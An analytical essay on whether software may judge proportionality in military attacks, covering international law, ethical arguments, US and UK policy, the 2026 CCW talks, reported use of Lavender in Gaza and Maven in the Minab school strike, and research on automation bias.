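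Pausing when uncertainty is high is sound advice, but the score is an odd measure of legality. An attack does not become lawful by passing the proportionality test for more than half of a planning session. The score also falls partly because the model ties military advantage to the assistant's authority. When the officer stops trusting the assistant, the modelled advantage of disabling the air defences drops below zero, even though the aircraft still need to get past them just as much. Less trust in the assistant might reduce the chance of success, but it is hard to see why it would make success worthless.

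The results follow from starting values and rates that Maathuis and Cools assumed. The simulation shows that the equations behave as they intended, with the assistant losing authority when conditions are too uncertain. They regard this as evidence that their model is effective, but no officer took part and no working program assessed a target. A real trial would need an officer, a working program, and someone able to say which of their assessments were correct.

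## Whether a human must decide even if software judges as well

If a trial showed that a program judged proportionality as well as a competent commander, most objections to automation would no longer apply, because they concern what software can do. But some lawyers would still say that the law of war reserves the judgement for people, and some philosophers think it would be wrong to let software decide even if the law allowed it.

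### Who the law addresses

The legal claim rests mainly on Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I, which places its duties of precaution, including the duty to refrain from excessive attacks, on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". "Those who" evidently means people. The ICRC adds that states and armed groups, as abstract entities, can apply the law only through what people decide and do. It concludes that the rules on attacks "presuppose context-specific human judgement".

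Neighbouring provisions support this argument less. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be "cancelled or suspended" in certain circumstances, without specifying who must do it. Article 51(5)(b) covers harm that "may be expected", also without specifying by whom. These differences are weak evidence either way, since the drafters in 1977 had little reason to choose their words with software in mind.

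A person can be responsible for a task without having to do it personally. A taxpayer is responsible for an accurate tax return but may let a program fill it in. A judge may use a computer to search for precedents but must decide the sentence personally. The legal dispute is about whether a commander weighing civilian harm is more like the taxpayer or the judge. The duty to "refrain" from excessive attacks fits the taxpayer comparison fairly well, because a commander who uses a reliable program to screen out such attacks has refrained from them. The ICRC treats the commander more like the judge, because it does not think people can delegate the legal judgement to a machine.

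The United States starts from the same premise as the ICRC but reaches a different conclusion. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", not on weapons, so the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. Nor, according to the manual, does the law forbid a weapon from selecting and attacking targets. The legal test is always whether the person using the weapon acted lawfully, which is also how Crootof defended the radar-hunting Harpy. On this view, a commander with good reason to trust a program's judgement could lawfully launch a weapon that relied on it.

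The ICRC wants a new treaty, and concedes that existing law does not answer every question about these weapons and that states disagree about what it requires. This is not quite an admission that the law does not yet reserve the judgement for humans, because states sometimes write a treaty to settle an argument about a rule that many of them think already exists. But no court has resolved the disagreement.

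### How far a person may rely on a machine

The ICRC does accept that machines can carry out "certain technical tasks", provided that a person assesses whether their work is good enough for the attack to be lawful. In a 2021 report on autonomous weapons, Vincent Boulanin and his colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) assumed that people must comply with the law, and treated how far those people may rely on machines as a question states still needed to clarify.

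Commanders already rely on machines for many facts. A gunner can use a laser rangefinder without checking each reading because engineers have tested it against known distances. Engineers cannot test a program's proportionality judgements this way as long as experts disagree about the right answers.

Even if a program judges proportionality as well as a commander, someone has to know that it does. The law judges commanders on the information available to them, so a commander who trusts an excellent program without evidence of its quality is in a weaker legal position than one who trusts an ordinary rangefinder with a test certificate.

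The ICRC also objects to opaque software, whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain. It compares using a weapon that relies on such software to firing blind. This objection applies even if the program judges well. But human experts can be opaque too. The lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the burning house could not say what was wrong, and his crew were right to follow him.

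Prediction seems more important than explanation here. The ICRC doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm when they can describe its behaviour only in terms of probabilities. That standard would be too strict for weapons in general, because gunners also have only probabilities for where a shell will land. But the gunners' figures come from many firings under similar conditions, whereas a swarm that keeps learning may behave differently than it did in tests. Freezing the software after testing would remove part of this difficulty, though the enemy and the surroundings would still change.

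The ICRC uses the duty to take precautions to argue for weapons that let someone intervene, but the duty could also favour using a program. If commanders knew that the program would approve 20 excessive attacks out of 1,000 and that officers would approve 30, they would need a good reason to prefer the officers. Where the two are equally good, as this section supposes, the duty gives no reason to prefer either.

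### Someone must be answerable

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. The programmer may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, the commander could not predict or control what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use the weapon if none of the three is responsible.

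In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller considers this problem significantly overstated and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. The Kunduz investigation, which ended without charges against Colonel Klein, gives him some support. An officer who honestly misjudges an attack lacks the knowledge that the Rome Statute requires for guilt, and so does one who honestly trusts a program that misjudges it.

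Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by the forces under his command. Software has no criminal intent, so on the usual understanding it commits no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. If an officer kept using a program that had approved three plainly excessive strikes, a prosecutor would probably have to show that he launched the fourth knowing what would happen. That is harder than showing that he ignored a subordinate's crimes. Legislators could close this gap by making it an offence to keep using a weapon after such warnings.

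The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give the public someone to question and, if necessary, dismiss. It would not justify a prison sentence, because a person can agree to take the blame for a death without having had reason to expect it.

Accountability also involves more than punishment. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons at Kunduz, wanted to establish whether the colonel had done enough to find out who was at the river. An officer can be asked what he believed and why he thought the deaths acceptable. If a program had made the judgement, the official who set its weights, the engineers who tested it and the officer who switched it on could each explain part of it, but perhaps nobody could say that they had thought those deaths were justified.

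An army could reduce this problem by naming one senior officer to approve the program's values and the conditions under which anyone may use it. That officer could at least defend the policy that led to the deaths. The need for someone to be answerable is therefore a good argument for making a named person responsible for every important choice about the software, but a weaker one for having a person weigh each attack.

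### Acting for reasons

Besides the codifiability argument discussed in the previous section, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even if a machine always made the right moral decision, it would be wrong to use it, because it could not act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but is unmoved by the moral importance of what he is doing. Many people would object to sending him to war even if he never killed anyone unlawfully.

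Heller answers that this objection treats the weapon too much like a person. In his view, autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that humans have given them and decide nothing themselves, so when one kills, a human has decided to kill. The relevant reasons are then the human's, and they may be good ones.

Purves and his co-authors had anticipated such a reply. In a passage Heller quotes, they say that an autonomous weapon is "not totally inert", because its purpose is to decide who should live or die.

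Which side is right probably depends on the weapon. A commander who launches a Harpy wants to destroy enemy radars to protect aircraft. The weapon finds a radar and dives on it, so the commander's reasons seem to cover the attack. Now suppose a program has instructions to make lawful attacks on enemy positions and judges that four civilian deaths at a farmhouse are acceptable. The commander wanted lawful attacks in general but had no view about the farmhouse. Heller relies on a passage that describes a machine as an instrument of its programmers' will even if they did not foresee its specific behaviour. That explains who is responsible, but it is less convincing as an account of anyone's reasons for accepting those four deaths.

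It is still unclear how bad it is for such reasons to be missing. The sociopath is alarming partly because people suspect he will break the rules when nobody is looking. Without that suspicion, people living near a target might prefer a careful sociopath to a kind but careless officer. Human soldiers also kill out of a mixture of obedience, fear and loyalty, and their motives do not matter under the proportionality rule. A commander who hates the enemy has not broken the rule if the attack's expected harm was not excessive. If something valuable is lost when nobody has reasons for a particular killing, the law has never required it.

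### What the dead are owed

Christof Heyns, who had called for a moratorium in 2013, later put the objection in terms of the people killed. Heller quotes his 2016 view that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision", even if it is more accurate than a human. Heyns wanted a person to "decide afresh" each time whether to use force. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer similarly think human dignity requires, at a minimum, that humans make decisions about life and death.

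Heller answers that objections of this kind depend on a romanticised picture of war in which most killing happens face to face. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates at night does not see the people it kills or think about them one by one. If dignity requires a human to consider each victim, armies have been violating it for more than a century. A supporter of the dignity argument could accept that conclusion or reply that the crew's officer at least chose to attack this target at this time.

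Much of the argument from dignity concerns people whom a weapon selects as targets, whereas the proportionality rule protects bystanders. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complains that autonomous weapons reduce people to "data points", but families in an apartment block are already reduced to data points when 48 residents are multiplied by 0.25 on a collateral damage worksheet. An officer who reads the result, "12", and approves the strike has not considered any of those families individually.

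A more modest claim might survive this, that bystanders are owed a decision by someone who knew roughly how many of them were likely to die and could have refused. The officer who read "12" would meet this condition, but an officer whose weapon cleared the strike automatically, with no notice to anyone, would not. An officer who glanced at the number for three seconds would also meet it, so the condition secures only a little respect for bystanders.

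Someone who accepts even this version has to decide how many lives it is worth losing to have a human decide. The table uses invented numbers to compare how officers and a program would each do if they made the decisions in the same campaign. They do equally well in the first row, and the program does better in the others.

| Civilian deaths if officers decide | Civilian deaths if the program decides | Cost of insisting on officers |
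|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 300 | 290 | 10 |
| 300 | 240 | 60 |

When the program judges only as well as the officers, respect for the dead can decide the matter without causing more deaths. In the last row, 60 people die so that a human can make the decision. Someone who regards the human decision as an absolute requirement has to accept those deaths, and the relatives of the dead might reasonably ask who benefited. Someone who treats dignity as a tie-breaker would let the program decide as soon as it saved one life. Many people would probably choose something in between, but the argument from dignity does not establish how many deaths would be too many. The argument is most persuasive when software judges only as well as humans, as this section supposes, and gets weaker as software improves.

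### Heller's critique of the idealised human

These replies are part of Heller's broader argument against treating humanity itself as a safeguard. He divides the critics into those who think killing by machine is wrong in itself and those who expect it to have bad results. Some in the first group object on grounds of morality or dignity, and others say that a killer ought to suffer psychologically or risk his own life. Heller thinks the latter exaggerate how much soldiers reflect on the consequences of killing and how willing soldiers are to sacrifice themselves for others.

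Against the second group, he argues that the law of war requires much less understanding of other people's intentions than critics assume. Where it does require such understanding, he points to decades of psychological research showing that biases, physical limits, stress and anger keep people in combat from reliably perceiving what is in front of them or doing what they have decided to do. He expects it to be "only a matter of time" before better sensors and AI allow autonomous weapons to comply with the law better than human soldiers can.

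He also doubts the value of compassion, arguing that the law does not require it, that it does less good in combat than stress and anger do harm, and that it sometimes leads to bad decisions. The first point is right, since a strike can be lawful without being merciful. But for the same reason, comparing legal violations would miss some of the good compassion does. A soldier who holds fire out of pity when the law would have let him shoot saves a life that no count of violations includes.

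Heller finds one objection more persuasive than the rest, and thinks its supporters have understated it. It is that weapons that keep a country's own soldiers safe make it easier for a democracy to go to war, and weapons that also kill fewer civilians make it easier still. Suppose officers would order 100 strikes that kill an average of three civilians each, or 300 in all. If a program reduced the average to two, but its success encouraged the government to order 200 strikes, 400 civilians would die. Each strike could be proportionate, because the rule does not cover whether the government might otherwise have avoided the war. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. This is true, but the additional deaths matter just as much.

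He proposes "meaningful human certification" instead of the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners demand. People would certify that a weapon can comply with the law before anyone used it, and would not have to control each attack. The ICRC also wants a person to assess whether a machine's processes are good enough, but for each attack and its particular circumstances. The two positions differ mostly over how often a human has to make the assessment.

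Listing human failings does not answer Heller's opponents on proportionality, because psychologists cannot tell a biased officer from one with different values unless there is an agreed point at which harm becomes "excessive". The research Heller relies on is therefore strongest on perception and weaker on how people weigh lives.

A better answer is that, even if individual people are as flawed as he says, an army that replaces thousands of them with one program risks repeating the same mistake in every decision. If officers make 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving an excessive attack, they will approve about 20 such attacks. A program with a 2 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes it wrong every time, and no other errors, has the same expected number of bad attacks, but a 1 in 50 chance of approving 1,000 of them. Real software would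 fall between these extremes, and officers share errors too, especially when they have had the same training or an angry superior. Even so, software that is as good as a commander on average can carry a much greater risk of disaster.

People can also refuse orders. A government that wants to ignore civilian deaths needs many officers to go along with it, and some of them may object, resign or talk to a journalist. If a program does the weighing, a few officials can change a setting and every weapon will follow it. This argument holds even if the software judges well, as long as somebody can alter it. Refusal is an unreliable protection, though. In the Shehadeh strike, senior officials had reservations but accepted their superiors' decision. Heller could also reply that a certified program with locked settings would resist an illegal order better than a frightened captain. That might be true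 if the people giving the illegal order did not also control the settings.

This seems the most convincing reason to keep people involved once software judges proportionality as well as they do. It supports having an officer who can stop an attack, and perhaps more than one, but it does not show that officers must make every judgement themselves.

### American and British policy

Governments have mostly chosen words that let them avoid deciding between these positions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, although people often assume it does. American officials have explained that what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and how it is used.

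Much of the human judgement under the directive comes before a weapon is fielded. Senior officials must review a weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it, unless it is exempt. This somewhat resembles Heller's certification, although the directive also requires the people who use a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. A weapon that judged proportionality as well as a commander could perhaps pass both reviews. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, so future policy may differ from the 2023 wording.

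Britain's policy also relies on a vague phrase. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement can mean less than a decision, since someone who only chose the area and switched the weapon on has been involved. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee called for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, and criticised the government for having no working definition of such a weapon. Without a definition, it was impossible to say which weapons the 2022 commitment covered.

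Both countries joined some 70 states in a statement at the United Nations in October 2022. According to the ICRC, the statement stressed the need for humans to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". Heller notes that the signatories disagree about what meaningful human control requires.

### The expert report of September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draw up elements for a possible agreement. The group decided by consensus, so any one country could block proposed wording.

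The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft before delegates that summer. Paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control, with four sub-paragraphs on how to put this into practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the draft's assurances that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters, along with the ability to deactivate it. It also urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control".

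The paragraphs on the role of humans were among the hardest to agree on. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final week, shows that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, moved them to an informal session with a day and a half left. He had already deleted another paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening states' existing duties.

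The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes that weakened it. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. It also refers only to the law of war, whereas the draft covered all international law.

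Deleting the reference to ethics leaves supporters of the claim about dignity with less to build on in later negotiations. Deleting the provision on predictability and explainability also weakens the case against opaque software, because the ICRC had described that provision as helping to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

The order of two words may also have changed. When presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Türkiye had used the same phrase a few hours before the adoption. Read strictly, the phrase requires human judgement but leaves open whether the control must also be human. A geographical limit built into the weapon might then count as control. This may read too much into a phrase from a spoken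 summary, but Human Rights Watch had asked for the word "human" before both "control" and "judgment".

Türkiye's delegate also said on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. The delegate said a weapon could still perform autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. All three joined the consensus, so the agreed text evidently does not settle whether a human has to weigh each attack.

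The report's definition of an autonomous weapon bears more directly on who decides. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It distinguishes between targets that people have chosen and a category from which the weapon chooses. If officers send a weapon to attack a particular column of tanks, they have chosen the group of targets themselves. If they send it to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the targets and falls within the definition.

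The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the same talks, described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that only recommends targets to an officer does not engage them. An agreement limited to weapons that fit this description would therefore not cover how carefully an officer should check a recommendation before approving it.

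### The mandate of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for such negotiations. The convention's members do not decide by vote, so this support was not enough to start negotiations there.

The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. The instrument could be a binding protocol to the convention. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement"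 and said the path to a treaty was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Some delegates objected to giving the group a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The newspaper, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

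Making the September wording binding would not by itself resolve the disagreement between Austria and Türkiye. If the new instrument required only "control and human judgment", a government could argue that its experts had exercised that judgement when they approved the software. To rule this out, the drafters would have to state when a person must judge, what that person must know, and whether one judgement can cover many attacks.

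## Human approval of targets proposed by machines

An officer who approves a strike on a target proposed by software has formally made the decision, but may not have weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Reports from Gaza and Iran give some indication of how much weighing officers do when software helps produce thousands of targets.

### Recommendations and information

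In 2023 the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock distinguished software that recommends a decision from software that supplies information for one. A program that labels a proposed strike "proportionate" recommends a decision. If it only estimates how many people are in a street, it supplies information, and the commander still has to judge what the number means for the strike.

Woodcock considers recommendation software unfit for judging proportionality. A model trained on past strikes compares a new strike with patterns in its data, so in her view it never judges the new strike on its own facts. It works by calculation, but the law has no unit for comparing lives with military advantage. She also argues that people can value human life because, unlike software, they are sentient and mortal.

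Officers also judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones, as Klein's firefighters did, so relying on past cases doesn't by itself disqualify software. Woodcock's stronger argument is that a commander can recognise that a fact matters even if nobody thought to record it, for example that a ceasefire begins in an hour. Her point about mortality may explain why software can't care about the dead. A commander who does care could still use a program's assessment as a second opinion, provided that officers under pressure would really treat it as one.

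She is less critical of software that supplies information, but warns that it too can influence legal reasoning. A commander who can't find out why a program marked a building as empty can't judge how much to rely on that label.

An army can also turn information into a recommendation without meaning to. A screen might show "militant: 92 per cent; expected civilian deaths: 8; limit: 15". Each item is only information, but an officer with forty such screens to get through will probably read the combination as permission, even though no program has compared the eight deaths with the value of killing this particular man.

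### What the officer sees before deciding

Software can influence proportionality judgements well before anyone approves a strike. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes how such software is changing the whole targeting cycle, the steps by which armed forces choose, check and attack targets.

Choosing which targets to show an officer excludes some options. An officer given a list of houses to bomb may never consider waiting until the wanted man is alone on a road. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, stresses that attackers must fulfil all their duties of care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. An officer given a finished proposal can't easily tell whether anyone looked for a less harmful way to attack.

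A program that scores how likely someone is to be a militant does not measure how important that person is. A cook who has lived in a militants' camp for years might score 98, while a rocket commander who hides well might score 70. If officers assume that a high score means a valuable target, they will overestimate the military advantage of killing the cook.

The harm estimate can look exact while leaving out much of the uncertainty. In an invented case, the screen shows one militant at home with ten civilians. The software identifies people correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the person it is tracking is at home in 80 per cent of strikes. In 100 such strikes, only 72 kill a militant. If the ten civilians are there every time, 1,000 of them die, along with eight people whom the software wrongly marked. That is 14 civilian deaths for every militant killed, rather than the ten shown to the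 officer.

When software proposes targets faster, officers have less time to review each one. An officer who has a minute instead of an hour mostly has to accept the score and the estimate rather than question them.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of such software in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza described a program called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in the territory a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then looked for people who shared them. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests characteristics such a program could use, including frequent changes of phone or address, which are also common to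 many civilians in a war zone.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that the program was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's results without examining the evidence behind them. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He thought he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

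This check could catch only one kind of mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's errors occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check would have missed all of those errors.

The 90 per cent figure may also have become outdated. B. said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold, 90 per cent of them militants, and a lower threshold added 17,000 more, only 70 per cent of them militants. The share of mistakes would rise from 10 to about 19 per cent, and nobody would notice without checking a new sample.

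The 20-second check did not include the proportionality assessment, because permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. A shortage of time may not fully explain why the checks were so short. B. did dozens a day, and sixty would have taken 20 minutes in total. He recalled that officers checked more carefully at first and did less once they found that the program was usually right.

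The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also emphasised that people made the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

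*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems. The officers described their own work, so their testimony is fairly strong evidence about their own units. But there were only six of them, and they may not have known how others worked.

### Casualty limits in Gaza

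The officers told +972 Magazine that the army set the permitted number of civilian deaths in advance, according to the target's rank.

| Target | Civilian deaths reportedly allowed |
|---|---|
| Low-ranking militant, before the war | 0 |
| Low-ranking militant, early weeks of the war | Up to 15 or 20, for a time only 5 |
| Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on several occasions |
| Ayman Nofal, commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade | About 300 |

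According to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2024 found that the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of targets when up to 20 civilians might die. The change came immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Officers could attack ordinary militants at home among relatives and neighbours. Country News adds that the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or vet targets. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but maintained that its methods were lawful.

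A limit of 20 can work in two ways. Like the American casualty cut-off value, it might determine only who may approve a strike, so that the officer still has to judge whether 12 deaths are too many for this particular man. Or it might replace that judgement, so that any number of deaths up to 20 is acceptable for anyone on the list. The IDF says that its procedures require an individual assessment of advantage and harm for each target. The officers told +972 Magazine that nobody made such an assessment for low-ranking militants. The two investigations largely agree on the number 20, but that doesn't settle whether individual assessments were made.

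If the officers are right, the person who set the limit did the weighing. But that limit, like any single limit set in advance, allowed as many civilian deaths for a man who guarded a warehouse as for one who aimed rockets. Allowing 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which the median officer accepted 50 for an entire enemy headquarters.

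The limits sometimes restrained officers. B. said attacks became really difficult when the limit fell to five, because a whole family at home would exceed it. The army later raised the limit again.

A limit also depends on a reasonable count of the civilians. B. said that at first officers hardly counted the people in each house because they could not tell who was at home. +972 Magazine reports that the automated software used for the count gave inaccurate numbers, and Nukta's summary of the *Times* investigation mentions a "crude statistical model". Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who compared such a count with a fixed limit would have been given both numbers, and could have judged little beyond which was larger.

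### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces used the Maven Smart System when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* counts more than 150 data inputs. The *Washington Post* reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

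Press reports in March also linked Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to Maven's work in the war, but did not establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg, reports that preparing target lists, including assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives, could take staff hours in earlier conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, staff using Maven did much of this work in minutes. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of less than a minute and a half per target. Many people worked on the list and some of the intelligence was years old, so this average is weak evidence of how long anyone considered a particular target.

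### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down the final count of 156 dead that the city's prosecutor gave in April. The dead included 120 pupils, 73 of them boys, so the early description of a girls' school was at best incomplete. The others were 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of them, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, puts the total at 168, and the *New York Times* reporting mentioned earlier put it at 175. Nobody has publicly reconciled these figures.

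The Pentagon's own findings were still secret in mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that a separate intelligence review had also run late. Most of what is public about the inquiry therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

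They described a series of avoidable failures. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images showed a separating wall by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system separate from the targeting database. According to the *New York Times*, the targeting staff used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. The 2015 instruction on collateral damage would have required a warning to the commander about images that old, though its secret successor may differ.

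No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the attack, the officials told Bloomberg. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on Maven, because they expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users wrongly believed it was checking for such flaws.

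Nothing published so far shows that artificial intelligence chose the school. The New Indian Express makes the same point, and the mistaken database entry was several years old. In the Minab case, people reportedly trusted software to catch an error, but that claim rests on anonymous accounts until the Pentagon publishes its report.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House dismissed the mission's report.

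If the staff believed the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, better judgement would not have saved the children without better information, as in Mosul. The analyst's note that would have helped was in another system.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as the officers using Lavender seem to have done when it marked the wrong man. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as the officials describe at Minab.

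Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both effects in 1999 by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges were correct.

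In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments closer to targeting. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which participants did not know was random, and they could then change their answers. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in more than half of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 50.

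Changing one's mind is sometimes right, however. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and an independent adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, the adviser alone will be right in 27 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.9) and the person alone in 7 per cent (0.7 × 0.1). When they disagree, the adviser is right about four times out of five, so the person should give way. The person should never give way to an adviser who guesses at random. Holbrook's participants had little chance to find out which kind of adviser they had.

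An officer who believed that Lavender was right 90 per cent of the time, and whose only other evidence was the sound of a man's voice, had a good statistical reason to defer to the program. Training him to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because he had no other evidence with which to check its score.

People don't always trust machines more than human advisers. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. They compared how far participants followed identical predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no evidence of automation bias. A colleague could not propose 37,000 targets, but an officer might approve a bad target from a respected colleague as readily as one from a machine.

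In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then receive a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm and change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or algorithm was. People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in the technology also mattered.

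If officers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make the problem worse by teaching them enough to trust the software but not enough to doubt it. But the participants were ordinary adults, not officers with years of training, and all the tasks had right answers that the researchers knew. Nobody seems to have measured automation bias in judgements about whether civilian harm is excessive. It could well be stronger there, because an officer who wrongly accepts a program's advice would hardly ever find out.

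### How such software could protect civilians

The same technology could protect civilians by flagging places, such as the school in Minab, that a database wrongly lists as military. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Zee News, citing a single anonymous source, reports that the tools have already found some anomalies. It is unclear how many of these were real errors.

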